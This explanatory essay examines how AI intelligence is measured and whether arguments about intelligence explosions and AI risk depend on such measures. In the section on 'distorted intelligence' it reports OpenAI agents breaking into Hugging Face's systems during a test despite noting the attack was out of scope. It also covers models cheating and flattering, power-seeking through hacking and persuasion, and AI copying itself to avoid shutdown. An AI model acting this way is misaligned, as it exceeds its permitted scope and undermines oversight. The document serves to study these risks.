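Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system with SAI can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure SAI by how fast a system learns new tasks.

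So LeCun's denial that general intelligence exists is no reason to expect machines to stay below human level. SAI is a more ambitious goal than AGI under most definitions, many of which require only that AI match people or outperform them at most tasks. LeCun does reject warnings about superintelligent AI, but on the grounds that intelligence doesn't make a system want to dominate.

Goldfeder and colleagues expect the best systems to be specialists, because memory and computing power are limited and training a model on unrelated tasks can make it worse at each. They write that the AI that folds proteins shouldn't be the one that folds laundry. General-purpose models can nevertheless do many kinds of professional work. Fable 5.2, for example, completed about two in five of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which come from 23 categories. Goldfeder and colleagues could answer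 that such models may be specialised internally, because some send different queries to different parts of the network. But if one model can contain many specialists, their argument gives little reason to expect separate systems for proteins and laundry.

Speed of learning is also hard to measure. Suppose system A learns bookkeeping in one hour and welding in 100, while system B needs ten hours for each. A's average speed is about 0.5 tasks an hour, about five times B's, but its average learning time is 50.5 hours, also about five times B's. Which system is more adaptable therefore depends on whether we average the speeds or the times.

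Goldfeder and colleagues consider their definition closest to Chollet's, but Chollet also accounts for what a system knew before it started. If we measure speed alone, a company could improve its model's score by training it in advance on similar tasks. SAI includes tasks outside the human range only if they have "utility", a term that Goldfeder and colleagues deliberately leave undefined. The range of tasks is therefore as open to dispute as in the definitions they reject.

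### A score built from ten human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, by contrast, Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors argue that a test of AGI should check for the abilities people have, because people are the only existing example of general intelligence. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analysis and which most major IQ tests now follow. The theory places broad abilities below a general factor and many narrower abilities below those. The test gives up to 10 points for each of ten broad abilities, and a score of 100 means AGI.

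| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The memory tests include recalling what someone said yesterday and applying a correction from earlier in the week. Both models scored zero on storing such memories. They got some credit for retrieval because they can quickly produce ideas from what they learned in training, but they lost points for making things up.

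Hendrycks and his co-authors don't offer the score as a prediction of how much work AI will automate. They also admit that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. But the theory groups abilities by how people's scores vary together, and machines' abilities may not divide up the same way.

The project website for *A Definition of AGI* shows scores for these two models but not for 2026 models. The newer models would probably do better at reasoning, since puzzles like ARC-AGI count towards it, but memory may not have improved as much. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, would probably have called today's models AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier. But he thinks they still can't learn from experience.

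### Whether strengths can make up for weaknesses

With an ordinary average, being very good at one thing makes up for being very bad at another. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that a system could score 90% overall with nothing for storing memories, and would then have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter total, using the economists' formula for bottlenecks in production with abilities in place of tasks:

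M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Each s is the score for one ability. When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p falls, the lowest scores count for more. At p = 0, where the formula would divide by zero, Fourati uses the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores.

Suppose one system scores 50 on both reasoning and memory, while another scores 100 on reasoning and 10 on memory.

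| Type of average | p | Even system (50 and 50) | Uneven system (100 and 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 | 50 | 55 |
| Geometric mean | 0 | 50 | 32 |
| Harmonic mean | −1 | 50 | 18 |

The uneven system has the higher arithmetic mean, but the even one scores higher on both stricter averages. Fourati's overall measure averages M over all values of p from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5 falls from 58% (one point above the total in the table) to 24%.

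Part of this fall depends on an arbitrary choice. GPT-5 scores zero on storing memories, so its geometric mean should also be zero. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with what amounts to a millionth of the full score, which gives a geometric mean of 16%. Using 1% instead would give a geometric mean of 39% and an overall measure of about 36%. Probably no memory test is precise enough to justify one of these choices over the other.

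The result also depends on how finely we divide the abilities. GPT-5 gets 70% for on-the-spot reasoning but zero on one part of it, inferring a hidden rule from feedback. When Fourati takes a weighted geometric mean of the parts, the 70% falls to 19%. With even finer divisions, most people would have some zeros too.

Fourati points out that GPT-5's 24% is close to the 18% that GPT-5 Pro scored on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, whereas 58% is much higher. This is weak support, because the puzzle score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. With more easy puzzles, 58% might have been the closer match.

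The appropriate average depends on whether one ability can substitute for another. *A Definition of AGI* describes how developers give models huge amounts of text to work with so that working memory can stand in for long-term memory. This is expensive and doesn't work well for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. It may work very well within a single long game, since GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's software for managing context.

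People compensate for weaknesses too. A deaf mathematician might score zero on auditory processing, which would make her geometric mean zero, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence. Someone who can't form new memories needs much more help than she does, even if every other ability is intact. Fourati is right that an average can hide a serious weakness, but no single exponent p could give both people a sensible score.

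### When one profile is above another

Researchers call AI's abilities "jagged" because a system can be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others that seem easier. We can tell whether a system is above or below the human level without choosing an average if one profile *dominates* the other, meaning that it is at least as high on every ability and higher on at least one. The dominant profile has the higher total under any of Fourati's averages and any weights, as long as every ability counts for something. Dominance requires only a ranking on each ability, so the sizes of the gaps between scores don't have to be meaningful.

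GPT-5 dominates GPT-4, scoring higher on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three. But neither of the two systems in the example dominates the other. With a weighted arithmetic mean, the uneven system scores higher if reasoning gets more than 44% of the weight, and lower if it gets less. There is no fact about which system is higher overall until someone explains what the systems are for.

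A well-educated adult would score 10 on all ten abilities in the table and so dominate GPT-5, but only because the scale stops at 10. A model that solves mathematical problems far beyond most adults gets the same 10 points as one that just meets the standard. *A Definition of AGI* acknowledges that current AI systems are "far smarter on some specific tasks" than well-educated people. If the scale went higher, GPT-5 would score above the adult on some abilities and zero on storing memories, so neither would dominate the other.

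Dominance also becomes rarer as the list of abilities gets longer. If two systems were equally likely to be ahead on each ability, independently of the others, one of them would dominate in half of cases with two abilities, but in only about 1 in 500 with ten. In reality, abilities tend to be correlated, in people as well as in AI models, so dominance is more common than this, especially between an old model and its successor.

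A machine that was better than every person at every ability would be above the human level on any reasonable way of combining those abilities. To reach that point, a machine would have to improve at whatever it does worst, so a rising average is a poor guide to how close it is. GPT-5's total score was more than twice GPT-4's, but its score for storing memories was the same. For a particular job, only the relevant abilities matter, which is why a chess program can beat Carlsen without being able to hold a conversation.

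### Scales based on the world's population

Human intelligence can be a useful yardstick even if it isn't general. Romero and colleagues give the example of horsepower, which engineers can use for both mills and light bulbs, although a horse can't do the work of either. But horsepower works because power is a single quantity. For intelligence, Romero and colleagues use 18 separate scales for different abilities and types of knowledge, each extending above the level of a typical person.

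A language model rates how much each test question demands of each ability, from level 0 to level 5. Other models then estimate what share of the world's population could answer the question, given a description of the people who took the test and their results. On the original scales, each additional level was supposed to mean that a tenth as many people would succeed.

Romero and colleagues found that the steps between levels vary greatly. Each additional level divides the number of people who succeed by about 32 for volume (roughly, how much material a question involves), 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge. At these rates, three levels divide it by about 33,000 for volume but only 130 for knowledge. An AI system's profile drawn from the original levels could therefore look flat even if the system's abilities were very uneven compared with people's. After correcting the scales, the researchers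 found that current AI stands higher on knowledge, relative to people, than on other abilities.

The factor was close to 1 for comprehension, so questions that the model rated as more demanding were hardly any harder for people. The comprehension scale therefore can't yet show where a system stands relative to the human level.

The population estimates are also uncertain, because no one has given these tests to a representative sample of the world. Romero and colleagues checked their method by giving models the results of one group of test takers, such as younger people, and asking them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were typically wrong by only three or four percentage points. On an international test of school mathematics and science, they were wrong by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was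 between 0.5 and 0.7. The group's unadjusted results had a correlation of about 0.83, so the models' adjustments seem to have made the estimates worse.

Many of the questions come from tests for schoolchildren, and few are at the highest levels. The scales are therefore least reliable at the top, where they would have to distinguish a system that matches the best people from one that surpasses them.

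## Whether arguments about AI risk need a measure of intelligence

The best-known argument for AI risk is based on the prediction that an intelligence explosion would make machines far more intelligent than the smartest people. Human test results are little help in measuring intelligence at that level, and if nobody can say how much more intelligent one machine is than another, it isn't obvious what the prediction means. Some versions of the argument need a numerical scale, but several other reasons to worry about AI don't.

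### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He favoured it, and his essay opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

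Most of Good's argument requires only an order, in which one machine or person is more intelligent than another. It doesn't require an overall ranking, because Good's machine beats people at every activity. But an order isn't enough to show that an intelligence explosion would follow. Suppose human designers have a score of 1 and the machines that follow have scores of 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Every machine is better than its designer, yet none reaches 2. To conclude that people would be left far behind, Good has to assume that the improvements don't shrink like this, which is a claim about the sizes of differences.

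### Chalmers and proportionality

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) states Good's reasoning as explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI within centuries.
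2. AI+ will follow within decades, because people can usually improve a method that has produced AI, such as machine learning.
3. AI++ will follow within decades of that, because each generation of machines can design a significantly better one.
4. There will therefore be AI++.

All of this assumes that no disaster prevents it and that nobody chooses to stop. The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the designers of the first. If the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and keep halving, no generation is more than about 21% more intelligent than those designers. Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural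 obstacle to his argument, though he thinks a 10% gain is more likely to lead to a larger gain than to a smaller one.

A critic who heard Chalmers present the argument objected, in a piece for IEET, that distinguishing AI from AI+ or AI++ would require measuring intelligence quantitatively. Identifying AI+ requires only a ranking, because AI+ means AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The critic is right about AI++, which Chalmers describes as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Comparing those gaps requires differences in intelligence to have sizes. Calling a system "100 times as intelligent" also requires a true zero.

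Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore considers only measures that fit our intuitions about what is far above human intelligence. He also restates the argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and other abilities that rise along with it, such as scientific reasoning.

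This removes intelligence from the argument, but his formal version still requires measuring the self-amplifying ability on a scale where ratios make sense. The abilities that people worry about only need to be ranked from lower to higher, because the argument requires only that a sufficiently good programmer can build a system that reaches any given level of them.

### Bostrom's equation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom proposed a formula for how fast a machine's intelligence would grow:

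rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's equation, a machine's intelligence grows at a rate equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the machine, and recalcitrance is how much of that effort it takes to add one unit of intelligence. The equation requires differences in intelligence to have sizes, because a rate of change is an amount gained per unit of time. Bostrom then assumes that a system twice as intelligent contributes twice as much effort to its own improvement, which also requires a scale with a true zero.

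Growth is dramatic if recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) reports that in Bostrom's example intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. A simplified version shows how much this depends on the scale. Suppose the first doubling takes nine months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so that infinitely many doublings fit into 18 months. The right-hand column converts each score to 1 − 1/score.

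| Month | Original score | Rescaled score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 13.5 | 4 | 0.75 |
| 15.75 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 16.9 | 16 | 0.94 |

Both columns put all the machines in the same order, but intelligence explodes on the original scale and rises at a steady rate on the other. If intelligence is only a ranking, neither description is more accurate. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a post on an effective altruism forum, says the biggest problem with Bostrom's argument is that he neglects the question of what intelligence is.

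But rescaling doesn't change what the machine of month 16 can do, or how soon it arrives. Someone who fears that this machine could design a pathogen has no reason to worry less because of the right-hand column. The shape of the curve matters mainly for forecasting, because anyone who forecasts by extending a curve has to choose which one to extend.

### Why growth might slow down

Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that machines may approach the human level. He objects to the assumption that growth in machine intelligence will stay fast for long enough. In 1960, researchers extended the trend in world population and projected that the population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

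Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easiest fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over 40 approved drugs in the US. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. Bostrom used Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to support his claim that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, could fall. He asked readers to suppose that roughly constant effort had produced the doubling. According to economists Thorstad cites, the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and the doubling continued only because companies kept spending more.

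Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is also weak. He argues that Alan Turing's design ability was only somewhat greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was and still unable to design a computer. Chalmers also needs a scale of design ability before he can call the gap between Turing and other people small.

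Thorstad's own use of measurement is less convincing. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold in 50 years, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research that found exponential growth in computing power but only linear gains in chess and Go ratings. But these are Elo ratings, where every 100 points multiply the odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.8, so a program that gains points at a steady rate improves those odds exponentially. Thorstad also says that nobody has supplied a plausible measure on which machine performance grows exponentially. METR's time horizon is now an obvious candidate, though it too depends on the choice of unit.

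The evidence about drugs and semiconductors avoids this weakness because it compares research spending with countable results. It is a better reason to doubt an explosion than any claim about how intelligent computers have become.

### Whether more intelligence means more power

In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), Kevin Kelly, a founder of the technology magazine *Wired*, argued that intelligence is not a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. This is a good objection to ranking mice, people and machines on a single scale, but it has less force against Good's definition, which requires a machine to surpass humans on every dimension.

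The same year, François Chollet argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* that intelligence depends on a body, a situation and a culture. In his view, a better brain would achieve little on its own, because most of what people can do comes from language, tools and knowledge left by earlier generations. Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) makes a similar point by comparing a Stone Age genius, who might struggle all day to get a pot of water, with an average American of this century, who can order drinks from across the ocean. Grace adds that more intelligence brings only moderate advantages even within one society, citing estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than those of average IQ.

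Even with a perfect scale of intelligence, the step from "more intelligent" to "more powerful" would be doubtful. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. Grace infers that we shouldn't expect a machine somewhat smarter than one person to outdo a whole society.

But the dependence on culture offers only limited reassurance about AI, because a language model has already learned from much of what people have written, and developers can run many copies that exchange messages. Grace guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and coordinating. She thinks their power will then depend on what people let them have, such as money, legal rights and positions of trust.

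Grace also calls the key concepts in the case for AI risk vague, but she means "control", "power" and "alignment with human values" rather than intelligence. She expects that people can clarify these concepts without ruining the argument. She challenges the argument more seriously by replacing "superhuman AI" with "corporation" throughout it. Corporations pursue goals, can do things no individual could, and don't share all of our values. By the same reasoning, they should have taken control of the future, yet most people consider them a manageable problem.

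One reply is that corporations consist of people, who may refuse to do something terrible or report it, and that corporations can't copy their best engineer a thousand times. Grace answers that the argument should then mention these differences, because superhuman ability and bad goals are evidently not enough. The reply also gives a reason to worry about AI doing most of the work inside corporations, since fewer employees would then be in a position to refuse.

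### Arguments that name particular abilities

In a 2021 report on whether AI might seek power, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith avoided the need for a scale of intelligence. He asked about systems that can make and carry out plans, understand their own situation well enough to act strategically, and outperform people at some tasks that bring power. According to Thorstad, the means that Carlsmith considers include hacking, financial resources, coordination, social influence and access to weapons.

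Carlsmith's argument requires only a ranking for each ability. To break into a bank's network, a system has to be better at attack than the bank is at defence, and it makes no difference whether it is 10% better or twice as good. The system also does not have to be good at everything. One that draws badly and misunderstands jokes could be extremely dangerous if it were excellent at hacking and persuasion. Someone who thinks intelligence is many separate abilities can therefore accept the argument unchanged.

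An AI system has to be compared with the opponents it would actually face. Grace points out that people also have AI tools, so a system that could easily have overpowered the defenders of 2015 might be evenly matched with those of 2026. She adds that some tasks leave little room for improvement; no machine can beat a competent person at noughts and crosses, for example.

Thorstad welcomes arguments that don't rely on an intelligence explosion, but thinks they have more to prove. If AI improves slowly, rivals and governments have time to react. If it lacks almost magical powers, proponents have to explain how hacking and manipulation would lead to a permanent loss of human control, which is much worse than a financial crisis. He notes that even the deliberate use of every nuclear weapon would probably not destroy humanity's long-term potential. These demands are fair, and they are easier to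 investigate than Bostrom's equation because researchers can test an AI system's hacking without deciding how intelligent it is.

### Self-improvement as the pace of research

The idea of an intelligence explosion can also be restated as a claim about research. Yudkowsky, who has long argued for taking the possibility seriously, described it in terms of the returns on reinvesting cognitive work and called it an open problem. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, explains that recent models often track how efficiently AI uses computing power. If an AI system can already do research as well as a person and becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Unlike "twice as intelligent", "twice as efficient" has a clear meaning, because the computing power needed for a given task can be measured.

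In these models, with a fixed amount of computing power,

rate of change in efficiency = k × A^(1 + λ − β)

- A is efficiency and k is a constant.
- λ shows how much extra researchers help. It is 1 if twice as many do twice as much, and lower if they duplicate one another's work.
- β shows how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β. In the three imaginary cases below, λ is 0.7 and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months.

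| β | Months for each of the first four doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 10.4, 9.1, 7.9 | Keeps getting faster |
| 0.7 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Steady exponential growth |
| 0.9 | 12, 13.8, 15.8, 18.2 | Keeps getting slower |

Taken literally, the top row implies infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats such results as a sign that the model must fail before growth becomes infinite. Each pass through the loop takes time, because each new system must be designed, built and tested. If that time can't fall towards zero, growth can still be faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite by a fixed date.

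The paper acknowledges that these models describe an explosion of labour rather than of intelligence, since efficiency isn't intelligence. It presents them as something of a lower bound, because AI could also do research to become more intelligent. A million AI researchers as good as human ones could still be hard to supervise, but that claim needs a separate argument.

The best recent evidence on the pace of research is METR's estimate that AI development at Anthropic has very roughly doubled in speed. Even this comparison can raise the problem of units again, because someone has to decide whether six months of progress now equals a year of progress before the speedup. Researchers can avoid this by asking how long the same improvements would have taken without AI.

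A doubled pace is also compatible with all three rows of the table. If AI tools made research twice as fast and then stopped improving, ten years of progress would take five, with no explosion. The process can sustain itself only if each improvement in AI brings the next one sooner, after allowing for growth in computing power and staff. METR's estimate is too uncertain to show whether this happens, and it covers only one company.

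The share of research that AI does is an even less direct measure because of bottlenecks. It could rise to 80% while most projects were still waiting for experiments to finish.

### Which risks need AI to do most jobs

The argument about lost leverage depends on AI actually doing most paid work. If AI did 90% of the work and electricians did the rest, the electricians could still strike, but almost nobody else could. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists other dangers, such as a takeover by whoever controls the most advanced AI, and new weapons such as drone swarms and engineered diseases. Most of these dangers could arise with much less automation.

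| Danger | Work AI would have to do | Scale of intelligence needed |
|---|---|---|
| People lose their economic leverage | Most paid work | None |
| AI rapidly improves itself | AI research | None if stated as the pace of research |
| An AI system takes control | Planning, hacking, persuasion | An order for each ability |
| A small group seizes power | Much of the work of soldiers, police and officials | None |
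| Someone makes a biological weapon | A few tasks in biology | None |

A low score on the Remote Labor Index is therefore good evidence against an early loss of leverage, but weak evidence about the other dangers. A model that can't design an engagement ring may still be able to help with a pathogen. AI research is a single field, so companies could automate it while people still did nearly all other jobs.

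Widespread automation would nevertheless make it easier for an AI system to take control. Grace argues that the outcome depends partly on how much of the world's thinking AI does, and how much of that thinking serves the AI's own goals. A few systems slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't overpower humanity, but AI systems that already ran the banks, power stations and armies would need to take much less by force.

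## Who holds which positions, and why evidence has not settled them

Few people in the AI debate have directly answered both the work question and the measurement question, but many have said enough to show roughly where they stand.

| Person | Whether intelligence is a quantity | Whether AI will soon do most paid work |
|---|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Scores AI from 0 to 100 on human abilities | His centre suggests AI may soon do all remote work |
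| Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland | Forecast superintelligence | Their group gives a 35–65% chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | Human intelligence is general | AGI between 2031 and 2036 |
| Daron Acemoglu | Intelligence is "general-purpose and holistic" | No, about 5% of it in ten years |
| Yann LeCun | General intelligence doesn't exist | Not with language models |
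| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Doubt that the idea helps to understand AI | No, it will take decades |

Hendrycks's scores come from *A Definition of AGI*. Hassabis and LeCun gave their views of general intelligence when they argued publicly in December 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *AI as Normal Technology* that seeing AI as a humanlike intelligence is currently neither accurate nor useful for understanding its effects on society. The AI Futures Project, which disagrees with them, interprets them in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, as saying that superintelligence is somewhere between meaningless and impossible.

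Nobody in the table both denies that intelligence is a quantity and expects AI to do most work soon. Someone could easily defend both views by arguing that companies will build an excellent specialised system for each trade. LeCun and his co-authors come closest to holding both, since they expect specialised systems to outperform people, but they give no date.

Acemoglu is the hardest to classify. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) quotes him as saying that intelligence is typically well adapted to its environment, but this doesn't settle whether it can be measured. The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists him with Narayanan and Kapoor as "the patient" in its map of the jobs debate.

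But in October 2026 he told CBS News that US unemployment could triple within a decade in the worst case. According to NDTV's *Unemployment May Triple In US*, he added that the first phase of the Industrial Revolution took 80 years, while today's change is taking one or two. Unemployment was about 4%, so tripling would mean about 12%. If AI replaced 5% of all work and everyone who had done it stayed unemployed, the rate would reach about 9%. His worst case therefore involves more job losses than his forecast implies, and people could put him in either camp depending on which of the two they had heard.

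The map also doesn't show who fears a catastrophe. Bengio writes that an AI could become a major threat without being completely general, although greater intelligence in more domains would increase the danger.

### Acemoglu and Gans on "distorted intelligence"

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In September Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and accused the industry of gambling with people's lives. Infobae's *Inteligencia distorsionada* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who is responsible for alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 10%.

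Acemoglu agreed that the race between the companies was irresponsible, but he explained the break-ins differently, first on X and then in *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026).

1. Companies train their models to score well on simple measures, such as user approval, completed tasks and benchmark results.
2. Each round of training for a particular purpose, such as coding or legal work, changes the whole model.
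3. The model may get better at that task in ways that distort how it behaves elsewhere.
4. The results are cheating, flattery and overconfidence, and a model that becomes more likely to fail as people demand more of it.

In their recorded reasoning, the Hugging Face agents noted that the attack was outside the intended scope of their task, but they continued because the task was otherwise impossible and other agents were doing the same. Acemoglu compares AI to a car with an impressive engine but steering and brakes that don't work. He says most people instead see a supercar that wants to take the wheel because it is better than the driver. He recommends simpler measures of success and separate applications for narrow fields, so that a model used only for legal work can't cause trouble elsewhere. He presents all this as a suspicion because the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure.

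The economist Joshua Gans replied that this is an old concern. In Nick Bostrom's well-known example, a machine told to make paperclips pursues that goal with disastrous results. Gans rejects the choice between superintelligent and distorted AI because such a machine is both. He also objects to keeping AI inside approved fields, which he argues would leave experiments to a few people and might have kept the public from ever using AI. He would rather deal with the harms as they appear, as societies do with people and their distortions.

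Gans and Acemoglu agree about what the agents did, but much of their dispute depends on what they mean by intelligence. If intelligence includes being well adapted to one's surroundings, an agent that breaks into a company to finish a test has a defect in its intelligence. If intelligence is only the ability to reach goals, the same agent may be very intelligent and have a bad goal. Both men would expect agents trained on crude measures to cheat, so the break-in can't show which of them is right.

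Gans makes the stronger argument about superintelligence, because an AI that cannot be stopped becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. His remedy is less convincing. People learn to live with one another's faults partly because most individual mistakes do limited damage, but those who fear AI most worry about a mistake that nobody could undo.

### Two months of argument between concerned and sceptical forecasters

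In spring 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether prolonged debate would bring the two sides of the AI risk debate closer together. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). For eight weeks the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which each had to summarise the other's view. A version of the study appeared in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025).

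The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, keeps the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year.

| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
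| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI surpasses people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes severe harm to humanity in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI displaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

After two months, the concerned group's estimate of the danger was still more than 160 times the sceptics'. Yet the two groups gave similar answers to a long-term version of the work question. Both thought AI would almost certainly surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking this century.

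Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's own summary noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned position left out that group's first point, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

The participants and researchers also proposed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. AI's economic effects in the next few years weren't a strong crux for either group.

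Such questions help so little because two people who agree on how likely an event is can never expect its outcome to bring them closer on average. Suppose that a concerned forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.1%. Both think there is a 20% chance that AI will show some dangerous ability by 2030. If it does, they will move to 40% and 0.3%. If it doesn't, they will move to 15% and 0.05%. The gap between them, now 19.9 points, will become either 39.7 points or about 15, and the average of the two, weighted by their chances, is still 19.9. To expect to move closer, they need a question whose answer they disagree about, but in the institute's earlier forecasting tournament, experts and superforecasters often agreed about short-term developments in AI.

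The groups differed more about the long run. The sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. That comparison relies on ranking species by intelligence, so whether intelligence can be measured may matter more to this disagreement than whether AI will soon do most economically useful work. The groups also disagreed about how often AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

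The study was small, and its participants may have been unusually hard to persuade because the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly. Researchers in other fields don't always change their minds after working with an opponent either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had done so described a change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave a complicated answer.

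### What the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology agree on

At a workshop in July 2025, people from the AI 2027 and normal-technology camps spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Authors from both camps then wrote a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk.

Both sides expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks within a few years. They agreed that in 2029 it might still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris. They said nobody has solved the problem of making AI act on human values. They also thought that AI shouldn't control critical systems, that independent auditors should check the leading developers, and that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion.

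Most of the remaining dispute is about strong AGI, meaning AI that can do virtually everything as well as top humans, but faster and more cheaply. Both sides think AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that it would not be normal at all if strong AGI arrived within a decade.

| Subject | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Strong AGI | More likely than not within ten years | Not soon, because building it requires slow feedback from the real world |
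| Benchmarks | Some are important evidence about automating AI research | High scores don't show that the job is easy to automate |
| AI that does AI research | Rapid gains in ability | Bottlenecks outside the laboratory limit the gains |
| Safeguards if AI's values remain wrong | Will fail as AI becomes superhuman | Will help to manage the effects |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, although they think AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run.

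The statement helps explain why years of rising test scores haven't ended the argument. Both sides had predicted high scores, so the scores aren't evidence against either. In Princeton CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, Melanie Mitchell says a system that passes the bar exam can't necessarily do the other things we'd expect of a person who passed it. Narayanan agrees, because a lawyer's job isn't to answer exam questions.

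Some of the common ground has since disappeared. In 2025 all the authors thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world would still look much the same in early 2029. By November 2026 the AI Futures forecasters expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, which they think would lead to much more capable AI soon after.

### Why the disagreement lasts

Different definitions explain some of the dispute. *Why They Disagree*, a study of conversations about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts the premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. People who mean different things by AGI can argue for years without contradicting each other. But definitions can't explain all of it, because participants in the 2023 study gave answers to the same carefully worded question that differed by a factor of more than 160.

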